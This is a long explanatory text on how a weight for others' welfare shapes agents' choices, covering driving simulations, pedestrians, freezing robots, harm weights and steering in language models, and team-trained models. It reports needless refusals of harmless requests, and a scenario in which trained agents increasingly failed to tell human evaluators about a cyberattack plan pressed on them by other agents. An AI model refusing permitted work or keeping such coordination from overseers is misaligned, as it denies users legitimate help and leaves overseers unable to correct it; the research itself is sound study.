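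The coefficients in the formula suggest where one of these changes happens. When the driver behind is faster than the driver in front, each metre per second that the car travels above the front driver's speed gains it 1/13 for speed and loses it 4/13 for closing in, a net loss of 3/13. The driver behind gains 8/13, because the difference in speed shrinks. Matching the speed of the driver behind therefore becomes worthwhile at a weight of 3/8, or about 21 degrees. Poots tested nothing between 0 and 45 degrees, so the experiment cannot confirm this figure. The calculation supports the table on one point where the paper's text contradicts it, by attributing the 3 per cent at 45 degrees to the car behind.

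The car's own merging speed rises with the angle, even though an agent's own return should never improve as its caring weight goes up. Both can hold because merging speed is only part of that return. Discounting also favours merging sooner, even at a lower speed, which may explain why the selfish car was slowest.

The rise in conflicts from 2 to 7 per cent is also puzzling, because other road users should do at least as well at 90 degrees as at 45. But the formula does not include hard braking in their utility, so the car can raise that utility and still cause more braking. At 90 degrees the car also has no reason to avoid closing in on the car in front, because the formula counts that only in the car's own utility.

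### What an angle leaves out

In Poots's experiment the penalty for a crash stays at 20 whatever the angle, while in Crosato's it shrinks as the angle rises. At 90 degrees, only Poots's car would still avoid crashes for its own sake.

*SocialDriveGen* (2025), a method for generating simulated traffic, makes a related criticism of the single angle, that it cannot distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one, who cares little about others or himself. If Crosato's selfish car were not penalised for collisions, its angle would still be 0, but it would no longer have a reason to stop for a pedestrian who walks out regardless.

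The angle also does not specify what counts as the others' welfare. *SocialDriveGen* argues that a driver can realistically care only about another driver's safety and comfort, because the other's destination is usually unknown. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026), which studies congestion at bottlenecks, uses the sine of the angle to weight social welfare rather than the welfare of others alone. If social welfare includes the car itself, its own delay counts in both terms. A car at 45 degrees would then give others half the weight it gives itself. A "fully altruistic" car, at 90 degrees, would give others the same weight as itself, whereas in Poots's model it would give itself no weight.

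### Making room for another driver

A car that yields may achieve nothing unless other cars help. In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Behrad Toghi, Rodolfo Valiente and colleagues simulated a motorway with four automated cars and 20 human-driven ones, while another vehicle tried to join from a ramp. They adapted an existing driving simulator and modelled the human drivers with standard rules for keeping distance and changing lanes.

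Their reward separates concern for other automated cars from concern for human drivers:

reward = cos φ × own + sin φ × (sin θ × automated cars + cos θ × human drivers)

In the main experiments θ is 45 degrees, so the caring weight on each group is about 0.71 × tan φ. That weight reaches 1 when φ is about 55 degrees, instead of 45. Vehicles further away count for less. The reward for a successful merge has about ten times as much influence as the other terms, so it largely determines what the cars learn.

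When the automated cars were selfish, a human-driven car failed in most of its attempts to join. The table compares one considerate car with four, all set to the angle the experimenters had chosen as best.

| | One considerate car | Four considerate cars |
|---|---|---|
| Failed merges | 74.4% | 12.2% |
| Episodes with a crash | 74.5% | 12.8% |
| Average distance travelled | 268.5 m | 334.4 m |

With four considerate cars, one typically slowed down to hold back the traffic behind it while the others sped up and opened a gap. The experimenters designed the situation so that no car could do this alone. A single car that gave others more weight would still fail, as a single agent at the lever does in the Escape Room game. When the automated cars were considerate, both they and the human-driven cars travelled further on average than when the automated cars were selfish.

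Toghi and colleagues also trained cars at many angles from 0 towards 90 degrees and looked for the one with the lowest average of the crash rate and the failure rate. It fell between the two extremes, but the paper's text doesn't state the angle. The two rates measure almost the same thing, because vehicles in the simulator cannot stop on the ramp and a driver who fails to merge hits the barrier at its end. Neither rate includes the time that other drivers lose, so the results cannot show at what angle the cars start to give up more time than the merging driver gains.

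Two related papers each compare only two angles. *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021) compares selfish cars (0 degrees) with considerate ones (45 degrees). The merging car usually got stuck or crashed after about 220 metres among selfish cars, and travelled about 450 metres among considerate ones. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) compares 0 degrees with one tuned angle. The considerate cars improved safety and distance travelled most when the human drivers were aggressive.

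### A steady flow of pedestrians

A car that stops for one pedestrian may face the same choice again a moment later. Suppose it is already standing at a crossing, and a new pedestrian arrives every 4 seconds and takes 4 seconds to cross. If the car drives off, the next pedestrian has to wait 3 seconds for it to clear the crossing. Compared with leaving now, letting n more people cross changes the car's score by

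n × (3 × caring weight − 4)

Below a weight of 4/3, or about 53 degrees, the car should leave at once. Above it, waiting for each further pedestrian improves the score, so the car stays for as long as people keep coming. Each stop looks reasonable at that weight, but on a busy street the car does not move. In Craft World, an agent with discounted rewards switches in the same way from leaving at once to never leaving.

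The result changes if the car also counts a driver waiting behind it. Each pedestrian saves 3 seconds and that driver loses 4, so others are worse off overall and no weight makes the car wait. If the pedestrians come in pairs, each pair saves 6 seconds, and waiting becomes worthwhile again at a weight of 4/2 = 2. Crosato's formula counts one pedestrian and nobody behind the car, so the experiment could not produce this kind of standstill.

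Two considerate road users can also end up waiting for each other. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) uses a game in which a vehicle and a pedestrian meet. An AI player gets written instructions based on both players' angles, where a larger angle means a more accommodating player. The two angles should add up to about 90 degrees. If the sum is near 180 degrees, both players are too accommodating and progress is extremely slow, so the AI player should go first. If the sum is near 0 degrees, they risk a collision, so the AI player should slow down.

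When two players' angles add up to 90 degrees, their caring weights multiply to 1, as with Butler and Egerstedt's robots, so the players cannot both be too accommodating. The rule in the game is an instruction, not an optimum found by measurement.

### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

In the driving sweeps, the simulated people follow the same rules however considerate the cars become, but real pedestrians may learn that a car always stops. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses this using the game-theory model called chicken. In the classic version, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

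In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball explains that pedestrians today usually yield even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver might be drunk or not looking. If automated cars reliably stop, that threat disappears, and pedestrians can cross whenever a car has enough distance to brake. According to UC Santa Cruz, he concludes from the model that cities might shift towards neighbourhoods built around walking, but that slow trips through urban traffic might discourage people from adopting automated cars.

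The change could be sudden. Suppose a pedestrian treats waiting as a loss of 10 and being hit as a loss of 100,000. Stepping out is worthwhile when the chance that the car fails to stop is below 1 in 10,000. If human drivers fail to stop one time in 1,000 and automated cars never do, a pedestrian who cannot tell them apart should start stepping out once more than 90 per cent of cars are automated. If the pedestrian can recognise automated cars, stepping out in front of one is worthwhile however few there are.

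Millard-Ball himself raises this problem of recognition. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*, he writes in his paper that automated cars will arrive gradually and that people may keep waiting because they are unsure who is driving.

Even a car with a caring weight of 0 can be exploited, as long as it avoids collisions. In Crosato's experiment, the car at 0 degrees stopped for the pedestrian who ignored it, so anyone who convincingly pretended not to see the car could have gone first. Raising the weight extends the same advantage to people who hesitate.

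Yielding also delays a car more than a sweep shows, because pedestrians respond to it. If a car stops for two people on a trip and loses 8 seconds each time, it loses 16 seconds. If people learn that it always stops and ten of them step out, it loses 80 seconds. The switch point for each stop is the same, but a designer who chose the weight from the first figure would have underestimated the total delay fivefold.

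Measurements of real people support one part of this account, that pedestrians adjust to the room an approaching car leaves them. Crosato and colleagues compared their simulated pedestrian with data from a virtual reality experiment and a separate road-crossing task, and the model's curve for how often people accept a gap in traffic was close to both. Neither dataset tests Millard-Ball's stronger prediction, that people would cross more freely after learning that a car always yields.

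In *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, simulated cars that trained among cautious human drivers performed badly among aggressive ones, probably because they had learned to rely on the human drivers to make room. This suggests that software can learn to depend on people who yield, but it isn't evidence about how pedestrians behave.

### The freezing robot problem

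A car or robot can also stop because it cannot find a safe way forward. Trautman and Krause called this the freezing robot problem in 2010. The robot predicts where each nearby person might go, and the further into the future it predicts, the larger the area each person might occupy. In a dense crowd these areas eventually cover every route, so the robot stops even though people would have made room for it.

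Suppose two people walk towards a robot in a corridor 4 metres wide. Each takes up half a metre, and the robot's uncertainty about each of them grows by 0.3 metres per second on both sides. If the two areas lie side by side, after t seconds they cover

2 × (0.5 + 0.6 × t) metres

The robot needs 0.6 metres to pass. After 2 seconds the two areas cover 3.4 metres, which leaves exactly 0.6 metres. Any prediction further ahead shows no safe path.

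This calculation has no caring weight. A selfish robot built to avoid damage to itself would also stop, and lowering its concern for others would not get it moving. This kind of freezing also differs from freezing under an impact penalty, where the robot has a workable path but scores better by doing nothing. It helps to give the robot a better prediction, in which people react to it and step aside. Toghi and colleagues cite Trautman and Krause's work as an example of planning the paths of humans and robots together.

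A robot frozen in this way can look just like a car that is waiting out of courtesy. A designer can tell them apart in simulation by lowering the caring weight while keeping the predictions and the crash penalty the same. The courteous car drives on once the weight falls below its switch point, while the frozen robot stays where it is.

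## Language models: refusal, generosity and sacrifice

Language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, can help a user in a way that harms somebody else. Developers therefore have to decide how heavily to weigh harm to others against helpfulness to the user. With too little weight on harm, the model explains how to break into a house, but with too much it may refuse to explain how to repair a lock.

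Some researchers train models with an explicit weight on harm, which is close to the caring weights in the earlier cases. Others make a finished model more generous, or train a team of models on one shared reward. Their models' behaviour also changes, but these researchers don't vary a weight on others' welfare.

### A fixed weight on harm

An early sweep appears in *Safe RLHF* (Dai and colleagues, 2023). RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harm separately, and trained one program to predict each judgement. In the fixed-weight version, the language model's reward for an answer was

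score = helpfulness − c × harm

The harm figure is positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights and used GPT-4 to compare each trained model's answers with those of the model they started from.

| Weight on harm | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.5 | Gains in helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness |
| 1 and 2 | Smaller gains than with a weight that varies during training |
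| 5, 10 and 100 | Gains in harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness |

The paper places the useful weights between 0.5 and 5, but it gives no exact switch point because it plots the win rates without printing the numbers.

Dai and colleagues preferred a weight that rises when the model's average harm is above a set limit and falls when it is below. After three rounds of training with this method, human judges flagged 2.45 per cent of the model's answers as harmful, down from 53.08 per cent, and rated its answers as more helpful. In theory, a fixed weight should work as well, because a language model picks its words at random, and when an agent can randomise, every best trade-off is optimal at some fixed weight. The shortfall at fixed weights of 1 and 2 suggests that the right weight lay between those tested, or that training had not found the best model.

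Later methods also limit harm, but in different ways. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists one that replaces the limit on average harm with a high-confidence guarantee. It proposes another that leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off as the model generates text.

### Why a high weight leads to refusals

A made-up example shows how a weight on harm can make a model refuse harmless requests. Each cell gives a response's helpfulness, then its harm.

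| Request | Answer | Refuse | Refuses above a weight of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a burglary | 3, 6 | 1, −4 | 0.2 |
| How to kill a frozen computer program | 4, −1 | −2, −5 | 1.5 |
| The same, if the harm predictor misreads "kill" | 4, 3 | −2, −5 | 0.75 |

Answering the question about the frozen program is safe, but refusing is even safer, and the formula rewards the extra safety because its harm score, unlike an impact penalty, can fall below 0. If the designer counted every safe answer as 0, the model would answer the correctly judged question at any weight, but it would still refuse the misread one above a weight of 2.

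The change from answering to refusing is usually gradual, because this kind of training also penalises the model for drifting away from its starting version. If the starting version is equally likely to answer and to refuse, the best policy has

odds of refusing = e^(d/b)

where d is the score for refusing minus the score for answering, and b is the weight of the drift penalty. With b at 1, the model refuses to help with the burglary 27 per cent of the time at a weight of 0.1, half the time at 0.2 and 73 per cent of the time at 0.3. A smaller b makes the change sharper.

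### Harmful answers and needless refusals together

A model that refuses everything would do well on a test that counts only harmful answers. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) therefore measures both harmful answers and over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. Two common tests for over-refusal, XSTest and OR-Bench, use requests that sound risky but are harmless in context.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) tests how the weight given to harmful requests in training affects both refusals of harmless requests and unsafe responses. The researchers trained a model on example responses and multiplied the part of the training objective that came from harmful requests by 1, 0.75 or 0.5. Lower weights made the model answer more harmless requests on most of the over-refusal tests. But at 0.5, its scores on two safety tests fell from 0.96 to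 0.86 and from 0.98 to 0.88. If these scores are shares of safe responses, unsafe responses rose from about 4 to 14 per cent on the first test and from about 2 to 12 per cent on the second.

The same paper describes a method that changes how training affects a few internal directions linked to refusal. This method reduced over-refusal by about as much overall as lowering the weight did, with safety scores of 0.95 and 0.98. Lowering the weight therefore did more damage than was needed to reduce refusals.

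*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) varies the training data instead of a weight. As the share of harmful requests in the data rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the models became safer, refused more and reasoned less before responding. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason about a request first best balanced safety against refusals, so training that helps a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones can again achieve more than changing how much the training emphasises safety.

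Two other sweeps are exceptions to the rule that raising the weight on a goal never worsens performance on that goal. *BSO* (2026) raised a safety penalty from 5 to 50 on a small model with half a billion parameters. The best balance was at 30. At 40 and above, the model avoided risky answers too much, yet scored lower on harmlessness. In *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026), which trains models for longer conversations, raising the weight on helpfulness to 1 or 10 lowered both helpfulness and safety. The paper's explanation is that the model had learned to refuse first and then explain, and the higher weight disrupted this sequence.

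In each sweep, either training failed to find the best model for its objective, or the tests measured something other than that objective. So a developer who sees a model becoming less safe cannot assume that raising the safety weight will help.

### How far refusal resembles freezing

A refusal resembles freezing under an impact penalty, and here too there may be no useful weight on harm. Suppose a full answer to a medical question has a helpfulness of 4 and a harm of 2, a careful answer has 1.5 and 0, and a refusal has −2 and −4. The full answer scores highest when the weight is below 1, and the refusal scores highest when it is above 1. The careful answer is never best, so a developer who lowers the weight until the model stops refusing gets the full, unsafe answer.

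However, a gridworld agent freezes on its whole task, while a chatbot decides whether to refuse each request separately. The level of concern for others at which the model starts refusing differs between requests, so the share of refusals can rise gradually even if the model's response to any one request changes suddenly.

Many needless refusals also come from misjudging the request rather than from a high weight. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models were more likely to refuse harmless requests that were close in meaning to cues they had learned to associate with refusal. Adding harmless training examples that resembled those cues greatly reduced over-refusal while largely preserving the models' defence against attempts to trick them. By contrast, an agent that does nothing because of a penalty may already judge its impact correctly, so better recognition would not make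 it act.

A refusal can do harm or good. Dai and colleagues describe a model from their first round that declined to name an ideal murder weapon but then discussed which weapons were easy to conceal. The model from their third round refused and suggested where to find psychological support. Refusing can also leave someone without urgent information, for example about a medicine they have just taken. Giving every refusal a harm of 0 is therefore a mistake, just as it is a mistake to treat letting go of a steering wheel as safe.

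### Making a finished model more generous

Researchers can change a model's behaviour without retraining it, using a method called steering. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. To find a direction for generosity, researchers subtract the average activations for selfish text from those for generous text. They then add a multiple of this difference to the model's activations while it writes. The size of the multiple sets the strength of the effect, and a negative multiple pushes the model towards selfishness.

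In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered Qwen 2.5-7B at strengths from −5 to 5, using a direction they built from responses to 50 moral dilemmas. In the dictator game, the model receives 100 dollars and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say.

| Steering strength | Dictator game |
|---|---|
| Below −2 | Giving rises again, contrary to the intended effect |
| −2 to 0 | Giving is slightly lower than without steering |
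| 0 | The model gives 15 dollars on average |
| 3 | The model gives 55 dollars on average |
| Above 3 | Answers quickly lose coherence |

At both extremes of strength, answers became more alike, stated reasons stopped matching the choices, and some answers switched between English and Chinese. Sun and Zhang therefore focus on strengths between −3 and 3. The rise in giving below −2 may partly reflect this breakdown, although Sun and Zhang also suggest that selfishness and altruism lie along different directions.

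Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, first changed a single word in the instructions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, calling it either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The model gave away 49.1 per cent when called generous, 22.1 per cent when called selfish and 46.4 per cent when the instructions used neither word. Asking for generosity had little effect because the model already gave almost half.

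They then steered the model under neutral instructions. The amount it gave changed steadily with the steering strength, rising towards an even split at positive values and falling towards nothing at negative ones. Steering along the same direction also changed how it played other games. In the trust game, where the model decides how much to entrust to another player, it invested 2.8 per cent of its money at a strength of −1, 16.4 per cent at 0 and 43.2 per cent at 1. Steering barely changed its answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it was not simply raising every number the model gave.

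Zhang and colleagues calculated the average amount the model gave from its ten most likely next words, keeping only valid amounts and rescaling their probabilities. This makes the measurement precise, but it would produce an average that looked normal even if the model was close to writing nonsense. Their curve therefore cannot show where the model stops writing coherently, whereas Sun and Zhang's ratings of full answers can.

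Steering strength also can't be read as a caring weight. If each dollar given away is worth a dollar to the recipient, an agent that only weighs the other player's payoff against its own gives nothing below a weight of 1 and everything above it. The pull towards an even split suggests a concern for fairness. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions in which each dollar given became 25 cents or 4 dollars, where such an agent would switch from giving nothing to giving everything at weights of 4 and 1/4. Steering towards generosity raised giving in both. The extra giving in the 25-cent version is self-sacrifice, because the model gives up four times what the other player gains.

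### When more steering has the opposite effect

Steering can also make a model refuse more often. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often as steering strength increases, until the refusal rates level off. At moderate strengths, some steering directions separate harmful from harmless requests better than others, but at high strengths the directions have almost identical effects.

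In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), refusals of unsafe requests peaked at steering strengths of about 0.3 to 0.5, then fell almost to zero at higher strengths. At the peak, a model with 4 billion parameters refused 90 to 95 per cent of unsafe requests. It also refused up to about 52 per cent of the safe requests in XSTest. The paper attributes the fall to disrupted reasoning. A model under very strong steering may therefore stop refusing because it no longer works properly, rather than because it has switched to a plan that it scores more highly.

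The effects also vary between traits. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which steering was often unreliable or even counterproductive. A curve for generosity in one model is weak evidence about other models or traits.

Developers can also strengthen a written instruction. *IDEEA* (2026) compares a weak version, which asks the model to imagine being "a social-welfare-oriented person", with a strong one, which tells it to maximise everyone's total payoff. The strong version gives the model the rule used to score the test, so the paper treats it as an artificial upper limit. Success with this version shows that a model can follow the rule, but not that it would choose the rule without being told to.

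### A crew that shares one reward

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work in teams. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others, and they divide the work and exchange messages. The reward is the team's total, and training applies the same signal to every word any member writes. Within the team, this resembles a caring weight of 1. The objective has no separate term for anyone outside the team.

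Zarov and colleagues then tested the model in written scenarios at ten points during training, from step 50 to step 200. They ran the self-sacrifice scenario 30 times at each point. In it, eight crew members share a limited supply of air, and two have to leave, apparently to their deaths, for the other six to survive.

| | Step 50 | Best value | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of survivors, out of eight | 5.23 | 5.60 | 5.10 |
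| Unnecessary deaths per run | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Agents picked by lottery who comply | 61% | 77% | 68% |

Enough agents left in time in all 270 runs up to step 190. At step 200, two of the 30 runs failed. In those two, the crew drew lots, most of those chosen refused to leave, nobody else volunteered, and the air ran out on the seventh day with six or seven still aboard. If nobody survived those two runs, the other 28 averaged about 5.5 survivors.

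A simplified calculation shows how both too many and too few can leave. Suppose one more of seven agents has to go, all decide at once, and there is a chance q that exactly one other agent leaves. By leaving, an agent loses its chance q of survival. It raises the expected number of other survivors from 5q to 6 − q, so the switch point is

q / (6 × (1 − q))

When q is 0.5, leaving is best at any weight above 1/6. When q is 0.9, the weight must be above 1.5, because someone else will probably leave anyway. An agent with a weight of 1 should leave unless q is above 6/7. A lottery helps because the chosen agent then knows that nobody else is likely to go, but only if the crew treats the result as binding. In one of the failed runs, an agent chosen by lottery offered to leave if the group agreed, then stayed until the air ran out.

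The number of survivors therefore depends on how well agents coordinate as well as on their willingness to sacrifice themselves. Fewer unnecessary deaths could mean that agents had become better at agreeing who should die, or that fewer were willing to die. Compliance with the lottery rose over the same period, which suggests better coordination, although compliance at step 200 was not reliably different from compliance at step 50.

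### Less spite, but little help for outsiders

Another scenario divides eight agents into two teams. Each agent can keep its tokens, give them to its own team, spend them against the other team or put them in a pool that benefits all eight.

At step 50, agents spent 56 per cent of their tokens against the other team. That share fell to about 2 per cent at steps 150 to 165, then rose to 10 to 12 per cent towards the end. The share they kept grew from 20 per cent to between 47 and 58 per cent, and they also gave more to their own team. They never put more than 1 per cent into the common pool. The agents mostly stopped harming the other team, as a gridworld agent does when its caring weight first rises, but they did not go on to help it.

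In the other games, cooperation depended on what agents could expect from one another. When each agent could contribute to a public fund, average contributions fell from 81 per cent at step 100 to 31 per cent at step 150, then rose to 50 to 53 per cent by the end. When agents could also punish each other, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 per cent throughout.

In the stag hunt, choosing "hare" guarantees 4 tokens, and choosing "stag" pays more if at least six of the eight agents choose it. The share choosing stag fell from 98 to 56 per cent. In their written reasoning, the agents referred more often to the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but not more often to self-interest. A higher caring weight would not necessarily change this choice, because an agent that expects fewer than five others to choose stag can't help anyone by choosing it.

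All ten versions of the model come from one training run with one reward scheme. The versions at step 50 and step 200 differ in the amount of training, not in the weight on others, so comparing them does not show the effect of changing that weight. Zarov and colleagues also had no comparison model trained alone on the same tasks with the same amount of computing, so the changes could come from the shared reward, the tasks or longer training in general.

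*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to comparing two weights. It uses reinforcement learning to train pairs of language-model agents on games that mix shared and conflicting interests. Agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards, a caring weight of 1, cooperated, while agents trained with the ordinary version of the same algorithm tried to exploit their partners. The experiment tested only these two settings, so it cannot show how far below 1 the weight could be and still produce cooperation.

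### What a written scenario can show

By running the same scenario on successive versions of a model, researchers can detect changes in how it responds to that text. They can also discover a failure that nobody had seen before, as happened at step 200. Two failures in 30 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 21 per cent. If two failures had fallen at random among all 300 runs, the chance of both being in the last 30 would have been about 1 per cent.

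But nobody in the scenario really needs air, so a model can respond to the story instead of weighing a real loss. Small changes in wording can also reverse the result. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, two versions of the instructions for the same set of social dilemmas. One of the model's three choice rates averaged 0.95 with the original wording and 0.02 with a refined one, while the other two hardly changed. A switch point measured with a single prompt may therefore depend as much on the prompt as on the model.

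A model's account of its choice is less reliable evidence than the choice itself. In a game where Sun and Zhang's model owed another player compensation, raising the altruism strength from 0 to 5 tripled its rating for altruism but increased the amount it paid by only half. In another test, they steered the model towards forgiveness after a partner had betrayed it, and it wrote more about rebuilding trust but entrusted the partner with less money. Their games were also anonymous and mostly lasted one round, while an agent at work may deal with the same people for months and have a reputation to protect.

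Records of real work can fill part of this gap. During Avalon-M1's training tasks, which included writing software, the share of team runs in which a hired agent planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10 per cent to nearly 60 per cent. But an offer that saves the team time also raises the shared reward, so it gives little evidence of what the agent would do for someone whose welfare the reward leaves out.

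Zarov and colleagues tested one such case with a scenario modelled on an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents coordinated over an improvised message board and none alerted a human. In the scenario, other agents press the model to join a cyberattack. The model refused at every stage of training, but an agent reported the plan to the human evaluators in 77 per cent of runs at step 50 and in only 0 to 3 per cent from step 150. Up to step 180, agents still considered reporting it in at least 97 per cent of runs.

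## Finding the switch points before an agent is used

A designer can look for switch points by testing an agent at different weights or by calculating them from a model of its environment. Both methods can miss a change in behaviour, and the switch points they find can move once the agent is in use. A method from 2026 therefore adjusts the weight during use.

### Lowering the penalty until the agent acts

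The simplest search starts with a penalty so heavy that the agent does nothing, then lowers it in steps until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, call this the most obvious option but doubt that it is safe. Turner and colleagues are more hopeful. After their results on the board with the crate, they suggest that starting with a heavy penalty reduces the risk of deploying a careless agent.

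The search fails if no weight makes the agent choose the safe plan, as with the careful path around the vase. The numbers in this example are made up.

| Plan | Reward | Impact | Score at weight 7 | Score at weight 5.5 | Score at weight 4.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe plan | 4 | 1 | −3 | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| Harmful plan | 10 | 2 | −4 | −1 | 0.2 |

The agent does nothing at weights above 5 and carries out the harmful plan just below 5. The safe plan beats the harmful one only above a weight of 6, where doing nothing beats both, so raising the weight in smaller steps won't make the agent choose the safe plan.

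Armstrong and Levinstein also worry about step size. A designer might take a million steps through the range where the AI does nothing, then jump over the safe range with the next one. They also suspect that in many cases no safe range exists, because any useful action might have a large impact. Even the news that an AI has done something could influence economic policy or the development of later AI systems.

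### When lowering the weight works

The search can succeed if the safe plan earns more reward per unit of impact than every harmful plan. In the table, the safe plan earns 4 and the harmful plan earns 5. If the harmful plan had an impact of 2.8 instead of 2, it would earn only about 3.6, and the agent would choose the safe plan at weights between 3.33 and 4. The designer would then need to change the weight in steps small enough to land in that range.

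It is possible to estimate the range without listing every plan, provided that the task reward has an upper limit. Armstrong and Levinstein recommend such a limit, set at a level the AI can come close to without much difficulty, so that no enormous reward can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the limit is 1, a safe plan earns 0.4 with an impact of 1, and every harmful plan has an impact of at least 10. The safe plan beats doing nothing at weights below 0.4. A harmful plan can beat the safe one only below

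(1 − 0.4) / (10 − 1) ≈ 0.067

Between these two weights, the agent acts without choosing a harmful plan. The top of this range is six times the bottom, so a designer who halves the weight at each step can't skip over it, but one who divides by ten might. The estimate is reliable only if the figure of 10 holds even for harmful plans that nobody has thought of.

The starting weight also has to be high enough. With the scaling in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, any weight above 1 is high enough, because their agent never finishes at those weights. With an unscaled penalty, the designer's first guess might already be too low.

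Another approach, proposed by Armstrong and Levinstein, is to exempt the result the designer wants from the penalty. If that result contributes 0.8 to the impact of each plan in the table, the exemption leaves the safe plan with an impact of 0.2 and the harmful plan with 1.2. The agent now chooses the safe plan at any weight between 6 and 20. However, the penalty no longer guards against harm from the exempted part. If the AI's output is a message and the penalty ignores its contents, the message can still be dangerous.

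### Solving only where two plans tie

With a complete model of the environment, a designer can calculate the switch points exactly. For a handful of plans, it is enough to compare every pair. Even a small gridworld has far too many policies for this. Optimistic linear support, an algorithm by Diederik Roijers and co-authors, finds the relevant policies without listing the rest:

1. Find the best policy at each extreme, when only the task counts and when only others count.
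2. Calculate the weight at which these two policies tie.
3. Find the best policy at that weight. If it beats the tied pair, keep it and calculate where it ties with its neighbour on each side.
4. Repeat step 3 at each new tie until none of them reveals a better policy.

For example, the delivery robot has three plans. Driving through has a task return of 10 and a welfare of −8, the detour has 9 and 0, and carrying supplies has 5 and 1.

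| Run | Caring weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Driving through is best |
| 2 | Only others count | Carrying supplies is best |
| 3 | 5/9, where those two tie | The detour is better than both |
| 4 | 1/8, where driving through and the detour tie | Nothing better |
| 5 | 4, where the detour and carrying supplies tie | Nothing better |

The algorithm finds all three plans and both switch points in five runs. In general, if n policies are each best over some range of weights, it needs n runs to find them and n − 1 to confirm the switch points between them.

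The search can stop when no other plan beats two known plans at the weight where they tie. The graph of the best available score bends upwards and never drops below the line of a known plan, so if it touches that line at two weights, it can't rise above it in between. The graph touches each tied plan's line at the tie and at the weight where that plan was already found to be best. No undiscovered plan can therefore beat the pair anywhere between the two solved weights.

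The algorithm is "optimistic" because it first checks the tie where an undiscovered policy could raise the score most. This also lets a designer stop early with a known margin of error. If the weights on self and others add up to 1, after the third run no undiscovered policy could beat the known ones by more than about 0.7 at any weight.

In the example with the safe and harmful plans, the agent chooses the harmful plan at a penalty weight of 0 and does nothing at the highest weight. These two options tie at a weight of 5, where the safe plan scores lower, at −1. After three runs, the designer therefore knows that no weight will make the agent choose the safe plan. The run with no penalty is harmless in a model, but a real agent would carry out the harmful plan.

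### What a coarse grid misses

Most sweeps in earlier sections tried a fixed list of weights. Krakovna and colleagues' revised paper, for example, used eight weights from 0.1 to 300, with none between 3 and 10. If the harmful plan has an impact of 2.8, an agent tested at those weights does nothing at weights of 10 or more and carries out the harmful plan at 3 or less. All eight runs miss the range from 3.33 to 4, where it would choose the safe plan. Optimistic linear support tests the weight at which the harmful plan and doing nothing tie, about 3.57, and finds the safe plan on its third run.

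A grid can still narrow the search. A plan that is the single best choice at two weights is also best at every weight between them, so a new plan can appear only between neighbouring grid points where the agent behaves differently. Here the designer would need to search only between 3 and 10. They could halve that gap repeatedly, testing 6.5, then 4.75, then 3.875, where the safe plan appears.

### How learning error blurs a switch

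These calculations assume that the program finds the best policy at each weight. A trained agent works with estimates, and near a switch point the two plans score almost the same, so a small error can change which one the agent chooses.

At a caring weight of c, the robot's detour beats driving through by 8c − 1. Suppose that training adds a random error to this difference, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.4. The share of trained robots that take the detour then rises gradually:

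| Caring weight | Robots that take the detour |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31% |
| 0.125 | 50% |
| 0.15 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 93% |

The same error spreads the switch to carrying supplies over a range of weights eight times as wide. The share of robots that carry supplies rises from 31 to 69 per cent as the weight increases from 3.8 to 4.2. The range is wider because the person gains only 1 from this switch, compared with 8 from the first, so a given increase in the weight changes the difference between the scores by less.

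An average over many training runs would show a smooth curve at both switch points, even though each robot follows one plan or the other. A designer should therefore look at the runs individually. If they fall into two groups, the switch is sharp and the training is noisy. If each run lies between the two plans, the behaviour may be changing gradually.

Optimistic linear support is also sensitive to these errors, because it calculates ties from the returns of the policies it has found. In the simultaneous version of Craft World, the agent loses one step by returning the key and the bystander gains 90. If the estimate of that loss is off by up to half a step, the calculated switch point could be anywhere from 1/180 to 1/60 instead of 1/90.

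### Why a switch point moves

Even an exact switch point belongs to one environment. The robot's first switch point, at which it starts to take the detour, shifts as follows:

| Situation | Switch point |
|---|---|
| One person in the workspace, detour costs 1 | 0.125 |
| Detour costs 3 | 0.375 |
| Two people in the workspace, welfare is a total | 0.0625 |
| One of five people in the workspace, welfare is an average | 0.625 |

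A designer who tested only the first situation might choose a weight of 0.2. The robot would then drive through the workspace in the second and the last situations. Adding people can raise or lower the switch point, depending on whether the formula adds up their welfare or averages it.

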